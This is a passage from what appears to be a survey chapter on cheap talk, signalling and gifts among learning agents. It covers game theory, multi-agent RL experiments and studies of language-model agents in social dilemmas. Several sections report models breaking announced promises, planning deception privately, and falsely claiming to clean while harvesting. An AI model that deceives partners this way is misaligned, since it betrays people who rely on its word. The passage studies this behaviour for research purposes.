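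Programs can also reach high prices without the threat of punishment, as the Q-learners in the single game did when they failed to learn that defection was more profitable. Bertrand and colleagues regard collusion through retaliation as the stronger form. Buyers pay the higher price either way. A rival that explored more could profit by undercutting sellers whose estimates are out of date, but not sellers that have learned to retaliate.

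## Learned signals: what messages without commitment can change

The learners described so far could influence each other only through their moves. Cheap talk lets them exchange non-binding messages before they move. These messages affect payoffs only through how people respond to them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the common view that such messages never matter because anyone can lie and the common view that they reliably lead people to a good equilibrium.

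### When a listener has reason to believe a message

Farrell and Rabin's main example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, she will claim high ability whatever her ability, so the claim carries no information. A message is "self-signalling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

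Crawford and Sobel analysed the cases in between in 1982 and found that talk can convey less the further apart the two parties' interests are. Suppose Sally's ability t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like the employer to believe that it is t + b, with b = 0.1. The employer can't trust an exact figure, because Sally would inflate it. But she can truthfully say whether her ability is below or above 0.3. The employer then assumes the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like the employer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 she prefers the low message, and above it the high one. The general cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, so even this two-message exchange breaks down once b reaches 1/4.

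There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker sends messages unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither can gain by changing alone. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language, because such people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Language models that make promises in ordinary words also start with shared meanings, but simple learners that exchange arbitrary symbols start out babbling because their symbols have no shared meaning yet.

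### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A message about what the speaker will do should also be "self-committing", meaning that the speaker would want to do what it says if the listener believed it. A promise to cooperate fails both tests in Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, which is the running game with 8 added to every reward.

Suppose agent 2 sends a message before the game. Agent 1 still earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever it expects agent 2 to do, even if it fully believes a promise to cooperate. If agent 1 learns a separate probability of cooperating after each message, learning from its own reward lowers all of them. Any message that made agent 1 more likely to cooperate would benefit agent 2 whether agent 2 planned to cooperate or defect. Both kinds of sender would choose that message, so agent 1 could no longer use it to tell them apart.

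In a stag hunt, a believed message can change the listener's best action. But Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk would not help in a version where two stag hunters get 9 each, two rabbit hunters get 7 each, and if they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but it isn't self-signalling, because a player who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Players with either plan therefore send the same message, and the listener learns nothing. The objection depends on the rabbit hunter's gain when the other player hunts stag. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

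Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, using games with the same structure as Aumann's. Both players hunted stag in 86 per cent of pairs when one of them sent a written message before choosing a move, and in 16 per cent when there were no messages. When the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, the figure was 38 per cent, with large differences between groups. Farrell had suggested that the order might matter. A player who has already chosen rabbits has a reason to lie, while one who has not yet chosen may hunt stag because the other player is likely to believe the message. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders announced cooperation, but only 10 per cent of all moves were cooperative. Aumann was therefore too pessimistic about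 how people play the stag hunt, but the prisoner's dilemma results largely fit the argument from dominance.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where talk can do more to help players cooperate. In the model of *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), talk raises cooperation by reducing players' uncertainty about each other. Some uncertainty remains, so cooperation still depends on how much a player stands to lose by cooperating alone.

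### Learning to send bits

In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), an agent treats its choice of message as one more action. With two-bit messages, it learns a Q-value for each of the four possible messages (00, 01, 10 and 11) alongside its Q-values for cooperating and defecting. It chooses messages the same way it chooses moves, and the bits become part of what the agents observe. A message gains value when high rewards follow it, whether or not it is true.

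Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tried RIAL in three repeated games in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did only marginally better than learners without messages, which ended in mutual defection. In the stag hunt, it was partly successful. In the game of chicken, where a player gains by refusing to give way if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither does, one agent exploited the other almost as much as the game allowed.

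The learners computed their Q-values with simulated quantum circuits, which is unusual, but the circuits alone do not explain RIAL's failure. Learners built in much the same way reached mutual cooperation more than 87 per cent of the time in the same prisoner's dilemma when their messages carried reward.

### Public goods with an uncertain multiplier

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, studied messages among independent learners that did not always know which game they were playing. The game was the public goods game described earlier, except that the multiplier, here called f, could also lie below 1 or above the number of agents n. Each agent contributes all of its c coins or none, and agent i's payoff is

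uᵢ = (f/n) Σⱼ c·I(aⱼ) + c·(1 − I(aᵢ))

where I(a) is 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping. Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by c(f/n − 1), so it pays when f is above n. When f is below 1 it destroys value, and in between the game is the usual social dilemma.

If two agents have four coins each and the multiplier is 1.5, each gets 6 when both contribute and 4 when neither does. A lone contributor gets 3 and its partner gets 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so it is somewhat milder than the running game.

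In each round of training, the researchers drew f from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. "Certain" agents saw the true value, while "uncertain" agents saw it with random noise. Some uncertain agents also had a statistical model that estimated which of the possible values had produced a noisy observation. Each agent had one network for choosing its action and, if it could communicate, another for choosing a symbol from a fixed set with no preassigned meanings. Agents sent their symbols after observing f, and the action network then received both the observation and the messages. When only one agent was uncertain, only the certain agent sent messages. All the networks learned by REINFORCE.

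The table gives the average probability of contributing over 80 runs, in per cent, first without messages and then with them.

| Agent | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 2.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 0 → 8 | 2 → 32 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 95 |
| Certain, with uncertain partner | 0 → 9 | 1 → 17 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 90 |
| Uncertain, with certain partner | 17 → 95 | 36 → 96 | 61 → 97 | 80 → 97 |
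| Uncertain with model, certain partner | 36 → 47 | 54 → 64 | 68 → 77 | 84 → 85 |
| Both uncertain | 0 → 10 | 20 → 54 | 76 → 78 | 97 → 93 |
| Both uncertain, with model | 0 → 18 | 16 → 65 | 76 → 92 | 98 → 99 |

The rise from 2 to 32 per cent for two certain agents in the dilemma is surprising, since keeping the coins is better after any message. The training method may partly explain this. Orzan and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, so the agents were not following their game rewards alone. One term rewards senders for varied messages that depend on what they observe, and the other rewards receivers for acting differently after a message than after an empty one. With messages, certain agents contributed more where contributing loses money and less where it earns money, which looks more like disturbed learning than trust. The disturbance was larger with three agents. At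 f = 3.5, where contributing is the dominant action, the contribution rate of certain agents fell from 95 to 33 per cent when they could communicate.

When only one agent was uncertain, the certain agent exploited it. Orzan and colleagues say that messages helped the uncertain agent recover the best strategy at the two high multipliers, where it contributed 97 per cent of the time. But it contributed 95 per cent even at f = 0.5, so it was hardly using the messages to tell the games apart. Judging by the table, the uncertain agent's own contributions earned it about half a coin per game without messages and almost nothing with them. This fits the theory, since the certain agent gains from its partner's contribution whatever the multiplier and so has no reason to reveal the true value. The statistical model partly protected the uncertain agent.

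When both agents were uncertain, each could have helped the other by sharing its noisy observation, which might explain the rise from 76 to 92 per cent at f = 2.5. Sharing observations can't explain the rise from 16 to 65 per cent at f = 1.5, because an agent with better information would contribute less there. Cooperation at that multiplier seems to have depended on the agents not knowing they were in a dilemma. With three uncertain agents that used the model, messages raised the contribution rate at f = 0.5 from 1 to 73 per cent. This made the group worse off, because each coin contributed at that multiplier returns only half a coin to the group. These agents contributed between 73 and 82 per cent of the time at every multiplier, so they had almost stopped responding to it.

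The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same two main conclusions, that messages can help equally uncertain agents cooperate and that better-informed agents use them to deceive. In slides on this line of work, *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Grossi, Orzan and colleagues acknowledge that all the results are empirical and that they have no theory of when uncertainty helps. The group has also tried remedies in place of messages, and *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reports that reputation and built-in rewards for cooperating greatly increased cooperation in the dilemmas.

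### Testing whether a message matters

A learned symbol may look meaningful and have no effect on anyone. Orzan and colleagues checked for this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the message m reduces uncertainty about an action a:

MI = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all combinations of actions and messages. Suppose a sender uses two messages equally often. The mutual information is one bit if the receiver always cooperates after one message and always defects after the other, and zero if it cooperates equally often after both.

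"Speaker consistency" measures how strongly an agent's messages are related to its own actions, and "instantaneous coordination" measures how strongly they are related to another agent's actions. When one agent was uncertain and had no statistical model, instantaneous coordination was relatively high, but speaker consistency was low because the sender did not act in line with its messages. Orzan and colleagues take this as evidence of deception. Low speaker consistency alone could also mean that the messages were noise, so the case for deception rests mainly on the receiver's losses.

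Instantaneous coordination measures the correlation between the sender's message and the receiver's action, which can exist even if the receiver ignores the message. For example, if both agents can see the multiplier, the message and the action may both depend on it. A more direct test is to change the message while keeping the receiver's observation fixed, and check whether the receiver's action probabilities change. The added listening term makes this kind of comparison between the actual message and an empty one. But the agents were trained to increase the difference it measures, so a large value wouldn't show that listening benefits them.

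### Signals about facts

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best action is the same whatever it believes about the other agent. In some other games, a message about the state of the world can change the best action. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies one such game. Two foragers start at a small food source worth 1 per time step. A larger source, worth R, lies d steps away, and neither knows about it. Foragers at the same source split the food. Each has a fixed exploration rate, the probability of making a random move instead of heading for the best source it has found.

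With d = 4 and R = 2.1, the pair's total discounted reward is 11,082 if one forager explores and the other stays. This is an equilibrium, but so is a worse outcome in which both explore and the total is 9,357. When both explore, they spend time travelling, often leave the near source unused, and have to share the distant one if they both reach it. When Wolfe and Plotkin let the foragers adjust their rates in small steps, 83 per cent of starting points led to both exploring.

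The researchers then added a signal that goes out automatically when a forager reaches the distant source. The other forager can respond by switching to a second exploration rate. In the only remaining equilibrium, both explore until one finds the distant source, and the other then stays at the near one. The total rises to 11,362, more than any pair of strategies achieves without the signal. The signal works because the discovery changes what is best for the receiver, who would now face a competitor at the distant source but not at the near one.

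Across the distances and rewards tested, the signal raised the total at the worst equilibrium by up to 20.9 per cent. Where both foragers explored too much, it removed between 45 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas in which both would gain from a better outcome, depending on how far ahead the foragers looked. It removed only 8 to 29 per cent of those in which one would have to lose. The signal can't help where both stay at the near source, because neither makes the discovery that triggers it.

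The signal is also reliable by design. A forager that could send it at will might do so before finding anything, to make its rival stop searching. The result therefore shows that reliable information is valuable, but not that learners would come to provide it.

### Cheap talk on networks

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. An agent's strategy sets whether it signals, whether it cooperates if its neighbour signals, and whether it cooperates if its neighbour stays silent, so there are eight possible strategies. An agent usually picks a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more. With a small probability it instead explores, meaning that it adopts a random strategy.

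On regular lattices and two other kinds of network where agents have about four neighbours, cooperation peaked at an exploration rate of about 0.001. It rose and fell in cycles. Agents that signal can spread among silent defectors by cooperating only with other signallers. Unconditional cooperators then replace them, because the model slightly reduces the payoffs of conditional strategies. Next, silent agents that cooperate only with other silent agents exploit the unconditional cooperators, and are themselves exploited by silent defectors. A little exploration restarts the cycle sooner, but too much breaks up the clusters of cooperators.

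This result depends on the network. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed despite the signals, and exploration barely raised it. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. The agents copy successful neighbours, whereas independent learners improve their policies from their own rewards alone. The main simulations used mild dilemmas, in which cooperating gave the partner at least 4.3 times what the cooperator gave up, compared with twice in the running game. Song and colleagues found that exploration stopped helping when the dilemma was stronger or when conditional strategies reduced their users' payoffs too much.

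## Language-model agents that promise before they act

Language-model agents can make promises in ordinary words, which their partners already understand. They are independent learners only in a loose sense. Each chooses separately from its own prompt, and researchers usually tell it to maximise its own payoff, but its weights stay fixed during the game, so rewards do not change its policy. In a repeated game it can still respond to earlier rounds because the prompt includes them, much as the frozen networks of Weis and colleagues adjusted to an opponent within a game. How it treats a promise must therefore depend on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

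### Promises that researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep public promises when they would benefit from breaking them. They had nine models play six single-shot games in groups of three to five. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B.

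| Game | Choice | Payoff to one player |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | contribute 0–5 tokens | tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Diner's dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
| Tragedy of the commons | catch 0–5 fish | own catch, or 0 if the total exceeds 3 per player |
| Volunteer's dilemma | volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; 1 for not volunteering, or −5 if nobody does |
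| El Farol bar | go or stay | 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5; 0 for staying |
| Weakest link | effort of 0–5 | 3 times the lowest effort, minus 2 times one's own |

The public goods game and the diner's dilemma are the most similar to the running example, because each has a dominant action that hurts the group. With three diners, for example, ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3 and lowers each of the others' payoffs by 2.

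In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They asked five times for every distinct combination of announcements and took the most common answer. They counted a promise as broken whenever the choice differed from the announcement. This method gave every model the same incentives to break a promise, but the models had not made the promises themselves and were instructed to maximise their payout.

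On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and varied little with group size.

Many of these breaches harmed nobody. Suppose three players share the lake, and one announces a catch of 2 while the others announce 4 each. If all keep their word, the total is 10, one over the lake's limit, and everyone gets nothing. If the first player catches 1 instead, it breaks its promise but earns 1, and the others get their 4 each. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted breaches by how they affect the player and the group, assuming that everyone else keeps their word.

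| Type of breach | Player's own payoff | Group outcome | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | higher | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | higher | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no higher | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no higher | no better | 19.3% |

The shares do not add up to 100 per cent, because one set of announcements can allow several kinds of breach. The researchers conclude from the first two rows that most models are more willing to break a promise when doing so does not harm the group.

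Individual models varied more than this suggests. In the three-player versions of public goods and the diner's dilemma, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took essentially every selfish opportunity. They broke 83 per cent of their public-goods promises, the same rate as an agent that never contributes, since one promise in six is to contribute nothing. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises in that game. DeepSeek-v3.2 always ordered the cheap dish when there were three diners, so it broke half its promises, each time to the group's benefit. Agents that always took the same action seem to have chosen as if there had been no promise. Their breach rate measures how often the assigned promise differed from the action they preferred.

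The "win-win" label also depends on only one player breaking its word. If all three players announce a catch of 0 and believe one another, each does best by catching 5, and each breach counts as win-win. But together they take 15 fish, and the lake collapses. Some of the models' explanations follow this reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of 0 but took 5, relying on the other players' promises. It reasoned that their announced fish were "already caught" and left room for more.

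Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. About half did not mention the promise, and the share ranged from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deceit. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could easily have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

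### Promises that models made themselves

People might feel more bound by a promise they chose to make. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced in turn what they would do, and then acted.

Even when the models made their own promises, they did not keep them reliably. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its promises in the diner's dilemma but 15.3 per cent in the weakest-link game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the weakest-link game and 61.9 per cent in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama-4-Maverick's breach rate ranged from 10.2 per cent in the tragedy of the commons to 98.6 per cent in the El Farol game. Where breaches were most common, more than 90 per cent of them were already in the model's private plan.

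Some agents broke their promises by cooperating. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke their promises just as often, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. A listener who has learned that an agent always reverses its announcements can predict its order as well as if the agent always kept them.

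Rates of promise-breaking also changed with experience. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 97 to 100 per cent of their promises in the first round and at most 10 per cent near the end. They became more honest but not necessarily more cooperative, since an agent that announces that it will contribute nothing and then contributes nothing is also honest.

The planned breaches may occur partly because the procedure requires every agent to announce something. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 agents talk freely in a resource-gathering simulation. In 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds in which agents had planned to deceive, they withheld information instead of sending a deceptive message.

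### More cooperative, or only more persistent?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied whether messages make an agent's choices steadier from round to round. They used four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a version of chicken, or "Harmony", in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does. The prompts presented each game in six ways, such as a business or team matter. Half the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before every move. The experiment covered 19,200 games.

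Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Behaviour was significantly steadier with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and less steady in five, all in social or team settings.

Cooperation rose as well. In the prisoner's dilemma it went from 58.6 to 82.1 per cent of moves, and mutual cooperation went from 42.2 to 72.3 per cent of rounds. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

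Resisting temptation probably explains little of this increase, because cooperation rose almost as much in Harmony, where agents have no temptation to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma (19 points against 23). Much of the gain came because messages stopped agents from alternating between cooperation and defection. Without messages, 80 per cent of Qwen agents in the prisoner's dilemma switched action after every round, and so cooperated half the time. With messages, Qwen's cooperation rate rose from 44 to 91 per cent. Gemma and Falcon alternated less and gained only about 10 points. Cooperation was also option A in all four games, so a bias towards option A could have contributed.

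To separate the content of a message from the mere presence of text, the researchers replayed recorded games. They kept the history fixed, changed only the text shown just before a choice, and read off the model's probability p of choosing A. If p′ is the probability in the next round, the chance that two independent draws differ is

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)

The squared term measures how far the agent's preference moved between rounds, and the other two measure its indecision in each round. An agent at 0.9 in both rounds has an expected switching rate of 0.18, all from indecision. An agent that moves from 0.9 to 0.1 has an expected rate of 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the change in preference.

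The table shows how many percentage points each text took off expected switching, compared with no text. A negative number means more switching.

| Text shown | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Unrelated text, such as "The sky is blue," reduced Falcon's switching as much as a real message did, and it had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen. Content still mattered, since all four models switched less after a real message than after irrelevant text attributed to the partner. Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points in live play, but its partner's latest message had almost no effect in the replays. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages, or the agent's own,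 caused the reduction.

### Taking the channel away

Because the small models alternated, it is hard to know how far these results carry over to larger models. In an earlier experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) removed talk from a group task. They built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons.

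Most of the 15 models emptied the lake within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. The researchers then removed the conversations for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs, and reported that overuse rose by 22 per cent. The weaker models failed even with conversation and were not tested without it, so the experiment does not show whether talking helps them.

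Talking may have helped the agents in GovSim work out a sustainable catch as well as commit to one. Models choosing a catch alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time, but in discussion they usually agreed on a safe limit. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took too much also lengthened survival by four months on average, without any promises.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes public-goods games with punishment in which reasoning-focused models free-rode more than other models.

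*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied only the communication channel in a 20-round public goods game among five copies of the same model. Each agent had 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token cost its owner 0.68 and gave the other four agents 1.28 in total, a ratio close to that of the running game. The table shows mean contributions.

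| Model | No talk | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.25 | 1.22 | 5.68 |

Seyedin and colleagues report that cooperation rose from 59 to 92 per cent with public communication, but they count any contribution above zero as cooperation. The average contribution also rose, from about 5.9 to 14.5 tokens. Private messages alone helped less, and Gemini contributed less with them than with no communication, which the researchers attribute to side deals. A private message also reaches only one of four partners, so it cannot set expectations for the whole group. Qwen contributed more when it could communicate, but broke a third of its promises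 under public communication.

Messages can also help deceptive agents at the expense of honest ones. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of Gemma 3 neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers reversed 10 per cent of moves at random, so agents could not tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. After mutual defection, messages raised neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation from 0.09 to 0.22. Deceptive agents usually promised to cooperate and then defected, but their partners could respond by defecting too.

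This defence was missing from a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that stopped apples growing. With messages, the payoff of a deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents cleaned more, which also helped the deceptive agent, while it harvested and often claimed to be cleaning. The group's total payoff rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so the messages would look like a success if judged only by social welfare.

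O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, measured how much negotiation helps an individual agent in a four-player conquest game. An agent's win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent when it could not negotiate. Only one player can win, so this is an advantage over rivals rather than a gain for the group.

### Habit, later rounds or self-interest

An agent that reasoned only about its own payoff would take the dominant action in a single game, whatever anyone had promised. Three of the nine models in the assigned-promise experiment (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) always did this in the three-player versions of both public goods and the diner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that models defected in single-shot games with or without reasoning enabled, so defecting does not seem to need long deliberation. Self-interest does not explain why DeepSeek, and sometimes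 Qwen3-235B, ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. It also does not explain why the small models alternated in Harmony, where every defection lowered their score.

The prospect of later rounds can give agents a reason to keep promises, but it cannot by itself explain why talk raised cooperation, because the groups without messages played just as many rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents that each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another. With their payoffs, a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 50 per cent, so cooperation was an equilibrium with or without messages. Messages may have helped agents reach it, as they help people in a stag hunt. In the ten-round games where agents made their own promises, honesty in the public goods game improved only after the agents had seen some results. Concern for reputation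 should have improved honesty from the first round, provided the agents knew that more rounds would follow.

Models might also have learned the habit of keeping promises from human text. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites psychological research in which group discussion led people to commit to cooperating, and they kept those commitments. But a general habit should also have appeared in the single-shot games, where most models broke more than half their promises. Human players also broke agreements in the conquest game, keeping 65.4 per cent of them compared with 70.2 per cent for the models, a difference that could be due to chance.

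The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Gemma 3, neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same for both, so neither can explain the difference. The choice of model also mattered. Given the same instructions in the three-player public goods game, GPT-5 broke essentially every promise that would have cost it tokens, while Qwen3-30B kept them all.

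## Gifts of reward between learners

Unlike a promise, a gift changes the payoffs. But a learner has to find out by trial and error whether giving is worthwhile, as it does with other actions such as moving or cooperating.

### The Harvest environment

Researchers first tested gifts in Harvest, the original version of the simulated orchard that Willis and colleagues later used. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. As in the later version, once agents strip an area of apples, none regrow there for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. This "tagging" doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the tagged agent can't pick apples while it is away.

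A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but groups of independent learners went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For about 900 episodes the agents were poor at finding apples, and the orchard stayed healthy. They then became good enough to strip it, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered without gifts, because the agents had learned to tag each other and fewer of them were picking at any one time. When the researchers disabled tagging, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable, so the recovery came from conflict rather than restraint.

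### Three rules for giving

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a second beam to Harvest. An agent that fired it sent a gift worth 1, which the environment split equally among all other agents in range. Ten deep Q-learners, which estimate Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table, played episodes of 1,000 steps. Lupu and Precup compared agents without gifts to agents under three gifting rules.

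| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | the value of the gift | none | unchanged |
| Fixed budget | none | 40 per episode | rises |
| Replenishable budget | none | 1 for every 2 apples picked | rises |

Under the two budget rules, agents could not keep unspent budget for themselves, so giving a gift did not reduce the giver's own reward. The recipient's reward was newly created, like a government subsidy.

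All four groups did about equally well for the first 1,000 episodes. Then the agents without gifts and both groups with budgets stripped the orchard, and their harvests stayed low from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. The zero-sum group dipped only slightly and reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. But the others recovered, and all four groups ended with about the same number of agents in play at a time.

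### What the gifts did in the orchard

Lupu and Precup found that the zero-sum agents learned to tag much earlier than the rest, so any payments for leaving apples on the trees were not the only effect of gifting. At the start of training, these agents chose every action at random, so a zero-sum agent often gave by accident and lost 1 whenever another agent stood in front of it. It could avoid this loss by tagging whoever stood there. The gifting and tagging beams had the same range, so accidental gifts also taught the agent how far it could tag.

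The zero-sum agents learned to tag before tagging was needed to protect the orchard. During the other agents' collapse, they fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as the agents without gifts but kept more of their competitors out of the game, so their aim must have been better.

To see whether the agents had also become less greedy, Lupu and Precup switched off both beams and ran copies of the agents saved at different points in training. Without tagging, every group eventually stripped the orchard, but the zero-sum agents took longer. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, they harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup believe that gifts had encouraged this restraint.

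That is possible, but these agents had also trained in an orchard where early tagging had reduced the competition. Other agents were then less likely to take an apple that one agent left alone, so the agents would become greedy more slowly even if gifts had no effect of their own. The results under the budget rules also count against the idea that receiving gifts made the difference. Agents under those rules could receive gifts too, and their orchards collapsed just as badly as the orchards without gifts. Unlike the budget rules, the zero-sum rule took each gift out of the giver's own reward. A useful control would be a beam that reduces the reward of the agent firing it and gives nothing to any other agent, but the experiment did not include one.

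The zero-sum group's rate of giving also fell to almost zero, and the budget groups' rates stayed slightly higher only because agents with an empty budget sometimes used the gift action to wait. Lupu and Precup compare this with a biological account of reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others that may help them later. Reciprocal altruism requires many chances to help and some way to identify cheats. Harvest offers plenty of chances, but the researchers had made the agents indistinguishable and their actions private, so an agent could not return a favour to the one that had done it or withhold gifts from one that never gave. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a related difficulty, in which agents benefit from helpful acts they never see, such as a neighbour leaving a parking space free.

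### Why giving never pays in a single game

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied the zero-sum rule in games small enough to analyse exactly. Each of N agents chooses a move and, at the same time, a gift gᵢ of zero or more, which the other agents share equally. If the moves s give agent i the payoff uᵢ(s), its payoff with gifts is

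uᵢ(s) − gᵢ + (g₁ + … + g_N − gᵢ)/(N − 1)

The last term contains only the other agents' gifts, so agent i cannot change it. Agent i gains exactly gᵢ by making the same move and giving nothing, whatever the others do. Giving is therefore strictly dominated, so no agent gives gifts in any equilibrium.

Gifts therefore do not change the game's pure equilibria, those in which no agent randomises. If agents play a pure equilibrium of the original game and give nothing, no agent gains by changing its move, and adding a gift only makes the giver worse off. Conversely, in any pure equilibrium of the game with gifts, all gifts are zero and no agent gains by changing its move, so the moves are also an equilibrium of the original game. Learners that settle on a pure equilibrium must have stopped giving by then, as the zero-sum agents in Harvest nearly had.

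This result shows a limit to what gifts can do. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) cites it and uses gifting as a baseline. Gifting earned less total reward than contracts in the simpler games tested.

### Risk and basins in the stag hunt

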